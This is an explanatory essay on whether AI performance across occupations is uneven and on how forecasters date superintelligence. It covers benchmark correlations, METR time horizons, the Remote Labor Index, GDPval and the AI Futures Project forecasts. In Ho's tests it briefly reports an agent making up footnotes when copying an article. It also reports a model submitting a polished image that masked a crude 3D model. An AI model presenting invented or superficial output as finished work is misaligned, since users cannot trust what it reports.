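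Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly in a group aged 3 to 15, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly every test, even if the improvements on different tests had different causes. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks spanning many years show higher correlations for this reason.

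Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best sum for what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark listed had a positive weight of similar size, from 0.30 for graduate-level science to 0.19 for very hard mathematics, so a model's score on this component is close to a plain average of its benchmark scores.

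The second component was only slightly larger than would be expected from random data. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, but comparatively weak at video, visual physics puzzles and very hard mathematics. The component got its name because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks this probably reflects Anthropic's priorities. The result is weak evidence that skill at using a computer and skill at understanding video don't always improve together, which matters for Patel's video editor.

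The first component therefore leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The components after the second were no larger than random data would produce, but the remaining differences may not be pure noise, because many small abilities, each affecting one or two benchmarks, would be hard to detect with so few models. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

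Other analyses differ on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and another from the same year found one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not having many abilities.

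Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world and heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. However, developers might buy such data even if the skills learned from it transferred well.

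It suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor, though outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks qualify. The transfer experiments suggest that we are somewhere between the two worlds, since *R* was usually above zero and often far below 1.

### Shared improvement and shared arrival

Even a perfect common factor would leave room for a long tail. Imagine five generations of a model, with scores in three jobs on a scale where 100 is the level of the best human:

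| Generation | Programming | Contract drafting | Video editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 15 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | 140 | 100 | 30 |

AI's scores on all three jobs rise in step, so every correlation is exactly 1 and the first component explains all of the variation. Yet AI matches the best programmers in generation 3 and the best contract lawyers in generation 5, when it is less than a third of the way to matching the best editors. At 5 points a generation, it would match the editors only in generation 19. Principal component analysis doesn't show these differences because it subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes the information about how far AI is from human level.

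If AI's score in domain *d* starts at *a* and rises by *b* with each generation, it reaches the best human's score of 100 after (100 − *a*)/*b* generations. Shared improvement means that *b* is positive in every domain. The single-problem view requires the much stronger claim of shared arrival, which means that (100 − *a*)/*b* is about the same in every domain.

Lagging domains can also catch up. Morris and colleagues illustrated their jaggedness index with two tasks, mathematics and visual puzzles. The newer Gemini model gained about five times as much in visual puzzles, the weaker task, as in mathematics. Two benchmarks can't establish a trend, but they show why today's gaps alone don't predict when each domain will reach human level.

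Greenblatt observed that essay writing has improved greatly, which is evidence of shared improvement across domains. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he added that it was difficult to name any hard-to-verify domain where models hadn't improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Mythos.

But the improvement in essays may not have come from practice at programming or mathematics. Developers also enlarged pretraining, paid writers and other experts, and trained models on human preferences. The experiments with conversation prompts show how much that last method can add. The evidence also tends to miss the most neglected domains, because tested domains come to mind most easily and the most neglected ones have no scores to examine. The cause of the improvement may not matter much for the single-problem view, because if human researchers could improve essay writing by imperfect methods, automated researchers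 could use the same methods faster.

As Greenblatt accepts, these improvements don't put Mythos ahead of the best humans. Predicting when AI will surpass them requires knowing how far it still has to go and whether progress slows near the top. Skills transferred only weakly to the hardest tests in the Guru experiments, which is a reason to expect some slowing if developers rely on transfer alone.

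Unequal progress is compatible with either view, depending on how quickly new generations arrive. In the example above, editing reaches human level 14 generations after contract drafting. At one generation every six months, the gap is seven years, which fits the long-tail view. If automated researchers produced generations five times as fast, the gap would be about 17 months. This assumes that each generation would still add 5 points to editing, which it wouldn't if the gains came from corrections by human editors working at their own pace.

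## Evidence on how evenly AI performs across computer-based work

If a few general abilities underlie all computer-based work, AI should perform at similar levels across occupations, or at least improve at similar rates, so that weaker fields trail stronger ones by a fairly short and steady interval. The long-tail view predicts wide, lasting gaps, because some fields improve slowly or start very far behind. The measurements so far show how big the gaps are, and sometimes whether they are shrinking. They can't show how quickly automated researchers would close the gaps, because they all come from a period when people still led AI research.

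### Time horizons outside software

METR first estimated time horizons from software and research tasks, and in July 2025 it estimated them for other fields from nine existing benchmarks. Where it had results broken down by difficulty, it could estimate both the horizon and how steeply success fell as tasks got longer. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed the same steepness as in software and solved for the horizon. This second method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task.

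Leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, took about 20 months to double. This shows that growth rates can differ a lot too, although driving isn't computer-based work.

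Gaps in level and gaps in growth rate have very different consequences. If a field's horizon is *k* times shorter than the leading field's and doubles every *D* months, it reaches the leader's present level after

*D* × log₂(*k*) months

With a doubling time of four months, computer use would take about 23 months to close a 50-fold gap, which is why METR described it as roughly two years behind. With a doubling time of 20 months, it would take more than nine years, and the leading field would have moved much further ahead by then.

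Even if AI improves equally fast in every field, it may reach a given level much later in some than in others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which at present rates of progress implies lags of years for some fields. For example, if the time horizon in one field were a thousandth of that in another and both doubled every four months, the delay would be 40 months.

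METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had only a few fields with short horizons and said it could not tell whether they would catch up or stall. One cause of the weakness in computer use may have been trivial. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Such a defect can hold back a whole field and then disappear within one or two model releases. It may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, a benchmark where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

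The method didn't fit video at all, because longer videos were only slightly harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Answering questions about a video is much easier than deciding how to cut it, so we can infer little from these scores about Patel's video editor.

### Written tasks from thousands of occupations

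*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more kinds of work. The MIT researchers started from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and collected written cases of 6,648 of them. Five of 41 language models responded to each case. People with experience of the job then gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would receive each answer. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

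Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 varied fairly little by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study tested only work that a model can do in writing. It was 55.6% in computing and mathematical work, where developers have concentrated their training, and 63.9% in office administration. This doesn't show that AI is better at office administration than at programming, because the computing tasks took people longer, about 20 hours on average compared with three, and workers in each field applied their own field's standards. But the results do count against the idea that AI still can't do most written work outside programming.

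The paper's title refers to two ways AI could progress. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly makes a band of longer tasks possible, like a wave breaking over them. If they fall gently, AI improves a little at everything, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found a gentle slope. A 60% success rate would fall to about 53% on tasks ten times longer, compared with about 34% under the slope they calculated from METR's data.

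This difference makes doubling times hard to compare. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by *b* when a task gets ten times longer, and rise by *δ* each year as models improve. Then the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every

*b* × log₁₀(2) / *δ* years

Mertens and colleagues report a *b* of 0.27 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, which imply a yearly improvement *δ* of about 0.36. With METR's steeper *b* of 1.08, the same *δ* would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. The 2.7-month figure is therefore so short mostly because task length has little effect on success in the MIT data. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

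Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by broadly similar amounts in nearly every job family. This is the most direct evidence that AI improves at similar rates across occupations, though it covers little more than a year.

The study leaves out much of what might separate one occupation from another. Everything a model needed was in the prompt, and it answered in at most 700 words of text. It did not open files, use software or negotiate with anyone. The study could include a video editor's written plan for an episode, but not the edited episode. Some cases represented more than a week of human work, which a page and a half of text probably cannot stand in for fully. The researchers reply that raters judged the cases realistic and that few answers came close to the word limit. They also found that badly estimated task times could explain the gentle slope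 only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests finished products instead of written answers, and its scores are much lower. Its 240 projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. The researchers bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

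At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Fable. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, which gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models, because it costs more to run. Even so, a sixfold rise in less than a year is fast for work that includes many fields outside programming.

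Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, and if anything slightly easier. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a professional can do quickly but current models still can't do. The same models can finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work therefore matters more here than its length, which limits the use of time horizons as a single scale for every field.

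The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on earlier models. The judge ranked the newer models correctly but was too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI still uses 3D software badly. Automated researchers training models for neglected fields would have the same difficulty judging the models' work.

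### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a very different impression. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's output with that of experts on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In 2025 the best models were approaching the experts' quality, and results were improving roughly linearly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

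GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the same model matched experts on one broad collection of valuable computer-based work and failed almost completely on another. GDPval's tasks are shorter, with a median of about 2.3 hours, but length can't explain much of the gap if it makes no difference within the Remote Labor Index. The content of the work explains the gap better. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The Remote Labor Index's projects depend far more on images, sound, 3D models and specialist software.

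Neither benchmark covers a complete job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that rising scores probably mean AI is becoming more useful. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over an entire profession.

### Two ways to score computer use

Since METR's comparison, researchers have replaced OSWorld with a harder version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) raises the average task from fewer than 30 agent actions to more than 250. Its 108 professional workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, require an agent to carry information between programs and websites. Typical failures, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), include losing track of a constraint, missing something that isn't visible on the screen, and not checking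 the result.

On this benchmark, a score of 20.6% for full completion can't be compared with one of 72.6% with partial credit. It would be a mistake to read the difference as a jump in ability. As *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains, the full-completion score counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, while the partial score averages the credit earned on every task. If an agent completes a share *p* of the tasks and earns average credit *m* on the rest, its partial score is

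*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

With *p* at 20.6%, an agent would need an *m* of only about 65% to reach 72.6%, so the same agent could have both scores. Which score matters depends on the work. A nine-tenths-finished expense report may save somebody time, but an agent that pays nine suppliers correctly and sends the tenth payment to the wrong account has created a problem.

Even two scores of the same type may not be comparable, because agents can have different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent run commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas most official baselines work only through the graphical interface. An agent that can edit a file by command avoids much of the clicking that caused many failures on the original OSWorld.

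### One researcher's job

In the February 2026 article, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI on three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and did not try hard to get the best results from the models, because he wanted to use them as he normally did.

| Task | What happened | When Ho thought success would be as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model | Claude Code made a working page, but its predictions were badly wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
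| Write an article from supplied data | Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small faults after two rounds of comments that Ho would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text into one system, then made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The difficulty of Ho's tasks for people was a poor guide to their difficulty for AI. He finds writing an article easier than building the interface, but he expected AI to master writing later because coding earns AI developers more and is easier to measure. Publishing the article takes him about two hours of tedious copying, and Claude's browser extension couldn't reliably copy and paste the text.

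He doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. For instance, if AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording. He thinks people tend to pick out a job's main task, predict when AI will manage it, and overlook work that becomes important only after that. This is evidence for a longer tail, though the forecasts are one person's guesses about tasks he chose for being difficult.

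Epoch AI expanded the experiment in October, giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. This is a partial-credit score, which measures the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of tasks they finished. Hong later tested newer models, and the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index were among those that fell short of its standard for employees.

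AI performs unevenly even within the research that AI companies are trying hardest to automate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's figures for its own staff. Coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users and 29% for building environments to train and test models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

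The gap between the best and worst of these activities is 54 percentage points, compared with 19 points between the job families in the MIT study. The two studies define success differently, but an average for a whole occupation can hide large differences between its activities. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the work of building environments, even in the company's own field. This matters for the single-problem view, which relies on automated researchers to build training tasks for all the fields people have neglected.

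### Which work gets measured

All these results come from work that somebody chose to measure, and developers and benchmark designers tend to choose the same fields. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to O\*NET's categories, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of its choices.

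The benchmarks covered 13 of 23 broad job families (56.5%). A family can count as covered when only a few of its activities appear, so this figure can overstate how thoroughly researchers have tested it. However, some of the missing families consist mostly of physical work, so their absence matters less here. Most of the benchmark tasks are in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of American jobs. The researchers estimate that management is 88% digital, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%.

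The benchmarks also test skills unevenly. They involve 85.4% of the skills on Wang and colleagues' list, but they concentrate on finding information and working with computers and include very little interaction with other people. The researchers attribute this largely to designers preferring tasks that are easy to describe and check.

This bias could make AI's performance look more even than it is. METR suspects that researchers build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would make growth rates look similar across fields. The Remote Labor Index excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, and projects that involve talking to a client. Reed expects AI to lag on these kinds of work, and an AI could score 100% on the index without being tested on them. The study by Mertens and colleagues covers the widest range of occupations,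 but it leaves out the same kinds of interaction.

Newer benchmarks cover somewhat more work. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces tasks for 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the combined total to 80 occupations. These new tasks take experts a median of four hours and usually require several source files. The paper's results use only the original GDPval tasks, so they include no scores for the added occupations.

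These tests also set standards far below superhuman performance. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI did as well as one hired freelancer. The top rating in the MIT study means the AI did better than an average worker. GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals, but not with the best person in each field. An AI could pass all of these tests and still be well short of ASI, and none of them shows how long it would take to get from there to ASI.

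Low use of AI in a field is even weaker evidence about its ability there. Ho notes that models match experts on GDPval while their economic effects remain muted, and concludes that the benchmark misses something. Slow adoption could also explain the muted effects. Mertens and colleagues gave their models all the information each task required, whereas a real firm may struggle to assemble that information, or regulations may prevent it from using AI at all. Ho's three failed attempts to use AI are better evidence of a gap in ability, because he had adopted the tools and was trying to make them work.

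## How each view leads to a date

To predict a date for ASI from today's uneven AI abilities, a forecaster has to estimate how much work remains in the lagging domains and how fast it will go. Two forecasters could agree on how much work remains but predict dates years apart because they disagree about how fast it will go.

### Dividing human research by a multiplier

AI 2027 contains the simplest version of the single-problem arithmetic. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need 95 years to get from the SIAR to ASI, and they divide that by a research speed multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000. The research would take 139 days at the starting multiplier and 17 days at the final one. If the multiplier rises by a constant percentage for each of the 95 years of work completed, the research takes about two months. Their simulation, which also varies the inputs, gives median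 dates of November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, five months apart.

The earlier stages follow the same pattern. The forecasters give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be an SAR. If it isn't, human researchers would need about 4 years to get from one to the other. Getting from the SAR to the SIAR would take them 19 years. Each stage therefore takes about five times as much work as the one before, but the median dates are four, four and five months apart because the multiplier grows almost as fast as the work.

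All these dates assume a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the forecasters have since replaced the model. Even in the original forecast, the range for the final stage extended to a million years of research by humans alone, which would take 500 years at 2,000 times the human pace. The 80% range for the date of ASI ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

The division works only for research that automated researchers can speed up. Suppose a domain needs *W* years of human research and *F* years of waiting for real-world results. With a multiplier of *m*, AI masters it after

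*W*/*m* + *F* years

If *W* is 95 and *F* is five years, the total is 5.4 years when *m* is 250 and just over 5 years when *m* is 2,000. Making research eight times faster therefore brings the date forward by only four months. If *F* is two weeks, the same speedup cuts the total from five months to one.

The main disagreement about timing is over how much of the remaining work belongs in *W*. On the single-problem view, nearly all of it does, since automated researchers can build the missing training environments and invent better ways to learn. On the long-tail view, many domains have a large *F*, for instance because AI has to do the job in the real economy to learn it. Research can still reduce *F* indirectly. If a system needs ten rounds of feedback that take six months each, *F* is five years. A more data-efficient system that needs only two rounds would cut *F* to one year. Faster research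 doesn't shorten each round, so in these domains it helps mainly if it leads to better data efficiency.

Greenblatt describes a lag that could lead to either sort of date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he writes that AI has quite bad taste and judgement in many domains, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that taste comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining may be progressing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

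Suppose AI needs four more years of progress to take over AI research, and needs to improve by the same amount to master work that depends on taste, but improves at that work only a half or a third as fast. It would then master that work in 8 or 12 years, which leaves a long tail of four to eight years after AI research. But if automated researchers made all progress five times faster from the fourth year on, that tail would shrink to between 10 and 19 months, as the single-problem view predicts. The four years and the uniform speed-up are only for illustration. Greenblatt's median of four or five years of progress in the first year is roughly the speed-up required, but it would have to apply to taste in every field, and he doesn't think taste currently generalises very well between domains.

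In 2025, many forecasters doubted that even a smaller speed-up would come soon. METR (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey on the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 8%. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times faster, which suggests these chances were too low, although the estimate measured benchmark results at a single company.

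### How long the last domain takes

The date of ASI also depends on how many domains remain and whether they lag for the same reason. For illustration, suppose that once AI has taken over AI research, the extra time each remaining domain takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of one year. The chance that AI still hasn't mastered a given domain after *t* years is then e^(−*t*), and AI masters half the domains within 0.7 years.

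If the delays are independent and *n* domains remain, AI masters the first of them after 1/*n* years on average. It then has *n* − 1 left, and the next takes another 1/(*n* − 1) years. Adding up all the waits gives the average time until the last one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

This is 5.2 years for 100 domains and 7.5 years for 1,000, so ten times as many domains add only 2.3 years. But the last of 1,000 domains takes more than ten times as long as the typical one, even though all the domains in this example are equally hard.

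In the purest form of the single-problem view, one missing ability holds every domain back, so all the delays are identical and AI masters every domain at the same time. The average wait is then one year whether there are ten domains or ten thousand.

When the delays are independent, the required share of domains makes a large difference:

| Share of domains AI must master | Average wait with 100 domains | Average wait with 1,000 domains |
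|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 4.6 years |
| All | 5.2 years | 7.5 years |

The number of domains has little effect on the date unless the definition of ASI requires nearly all of them. AI 2027's ASI had to beat people at every cognitive task, whereas the December 2025 definition requires 95% of remote jobs. If jobs behaved like the 1,000 domains in the table, that change of definition alone would make the ASI date about four and a half years earlier.

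Real delays are probably partly shared, as the transfer experiments suggest. If half of the average delay comes from a common cause and half is independent, the last of 1,000 domains takes 4.2 years on average. If only a tenth is independent, it takes about 1.6 years.

The example also leaves out differences in how much feedback domains need. Suppose 990 domains have independent delays averaging three months, and the other ten need five years of real-world results. AI masters half the domains in about two months and 99% in 1.9 years, but the rest take five years. A forecaster with a 99% threshold would say this supported the single-problem view, while one who required every domain would say there was a long tail. People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about who had been right, because there is no accepted list of domains to count.

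### Why two medians don't give the gap

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt gave median dates of around 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job. He also said that once he saw the first, he would expect the second within about a year. He remarked that the gap between his median dates is larger than his median estimate of the gap, and the two can differ without being inconsistent.

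Both can be true, because medians don't subtract as averages do. Here are five invented futures, all equally likely:

| Future | AI takes over AI research | AI beats everyone at every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2031 | 2037 | 6 years |
| 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2038 | 2041 | 3 years |
| Median | 2031 | 2033 | 1 year |

The gap is one year in three of the five futures, so the median gap is one year. But the median dates are two years apart, because the third future's date is in the middle for AI research and late for everything else. The average gap is 2.4 years.

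In this example, the second milestone probably follows within a year, but there is a 40% chance that it takes three years or more. Greenblatt's forecast is therefore more compatible with a long tail than it seems. Two published medians are also not enough to calculate the tail's expected length.

In 2026 he moved his dates for AI research earlier, mostly because AI had become very good at huge software tasks where it can easily check its work. He estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's, since AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. He nearly doubled his chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. This progress is better evidence about AI research, which has many checkable parts, than about fields where AI can't tell whether it has made a mistake. It can therefore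 bring the date for AI research forward while leaving the date for the slowest domains almost unchanged.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published in January, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. It put the automated coder at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, about one year before his TED-AI median, and at mid-2030 for Lifland, about three years before his. In a comment on the update, Greenblatt said his forecasts were close to Lifland's, with a somewhat earlier automated coder and a somewhat later TED-AI, but that his views weren't very stable.

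In April 2025, Lifland put TED-AI only a year after the superhuman coder. The gap is longer now, partly because the automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder and partly because the newer model predicts slower progress afterwards. In the December 2025 AI Futures Project post, he gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer. Part of that time would be spent getting from coding to the rest of AI research.

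The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added a new way to date the automated coder, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. If *U* is the uplift now, *U*\* the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and *D* the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, the remaining time is

*D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the automated coder would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it in the spring of 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027.

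The forecasters also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the methods agree only about coding. For everything else, the model has to convert skill at AI research into general ability, and the December post describes this conversion as very rough. It doesn't simulate law, diplomacy or video editing separately, so it can't estimate how long the slowest of them would take.

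The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data properly would delay his dates a little, at least where developers can't rely on synthetic data. He makes a bigger correction for AI's effects on chip development and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. In January, this put his TED-AI date a year and a half earlier than the model's. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lengthens the model's shortest paths from automated coder to TED-AI and shortens its longest ones. He gives a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would stretch the path to at least six months, and in most of his simulations he limits it to two, five or ten years.

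One reader of the April update asked whether the forecast meant a 50% chance by July 2029 that AI could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer. By definition, TED-AI is allowed to fail at 5% of remote jobs, and mechanical engineering alone could fall within that 5%. But architects, animators and video editors also need to judge shapes and movement, so an AI that lacked that skill in 2029 would probably fail at more than the allowed 5%.

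These medians have moved often. Kokotajlo's was 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, then moved back to the end of 2030. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. In a later update, the group expects the SAR in 2027 on that basis. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts has stayed about the same. In the discussion of the August update, Lifland agreed with a reader who found this somewhat concerning, given how near Kokotajlo's median date had become.

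### A simpler model in which the last share never arrives

METR's Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. Changing just one of those assumptions could move the predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes his alternative, which has eight parameters. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is in 2032.

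Kwa deliberately assumes that AI never reaches 100%. If *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *E* the effective compute behind the best model and *E*₀ the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, then

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₀)^*v*

where *v* measures how quickly better models take over more tasks. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the left side by 11, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by about 10 again. Each further step towards completion therefore needs a similar multiplication of effective compute. With Kwa's range for *v*, the step from 99% to 99.9% takes between about 30 and 16,000 times as much. His assumptions imply that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, and at that pace the step would take between one and a half and four years. Automation would speed it up.

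This is a long tail within AI research itself, but it doesn't stop progress. Most of Kwa's simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. He believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. But he built the model to predict when AI research will be automated, and doesn't use it to predict how long ASI would take after that.

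### Erdil's case for twenty years

A forecaster can also start from economic data. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He estimates that Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from jobs that can be done from home, which suggests roughly $20 trillion worldwide. If AI did all this work, the industry's annual revenue might be about that much. Extending the chipmaker Nvidia's recent revenue growth, he reaches that figure in seven or eight years.

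He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumes the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling. Seven doublings would then take about 26 years instead of seven, if the first takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before.

Erdil also rejects the mechanism that would speed up progress. He thinks research jobs are messier than the short-timelines argument assumes, and that researchers need real-world data and computing power for experiments as well as ideas. He adds that many of the best software improvements seem to work only at large scale. He admits that these arguments aren't very strong, but gives only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI software will improve ten times faster for several months without a large increase in computing power.

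His third argument is about how many AI workers the world could run. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces, and calculates that in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Computing power affects how soon AI could do everyone's work, but one system could be better than every human long before there were enough chips for that. TED-AI needs far fewer chips, since it only has to be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs at once on half of America's AI computing power.

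Revenue also depends partly on adoption, so Erdil's 20 years is a late estimate for ability alone. Revenue growth has not slowed as he expected, at least at the leading developers. The August update says that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, though the update's forecasters expected that to fall to between five- and sevenfold. Anthropic may have taken some of this revenue from rivals, but its growth is still evidence against a forecast that assumes slowing demand. Erdil's doubts about experiments and real-world data, the part of his case that supports a long tail, don't depend on revenue.

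### The same question with different finishing lines

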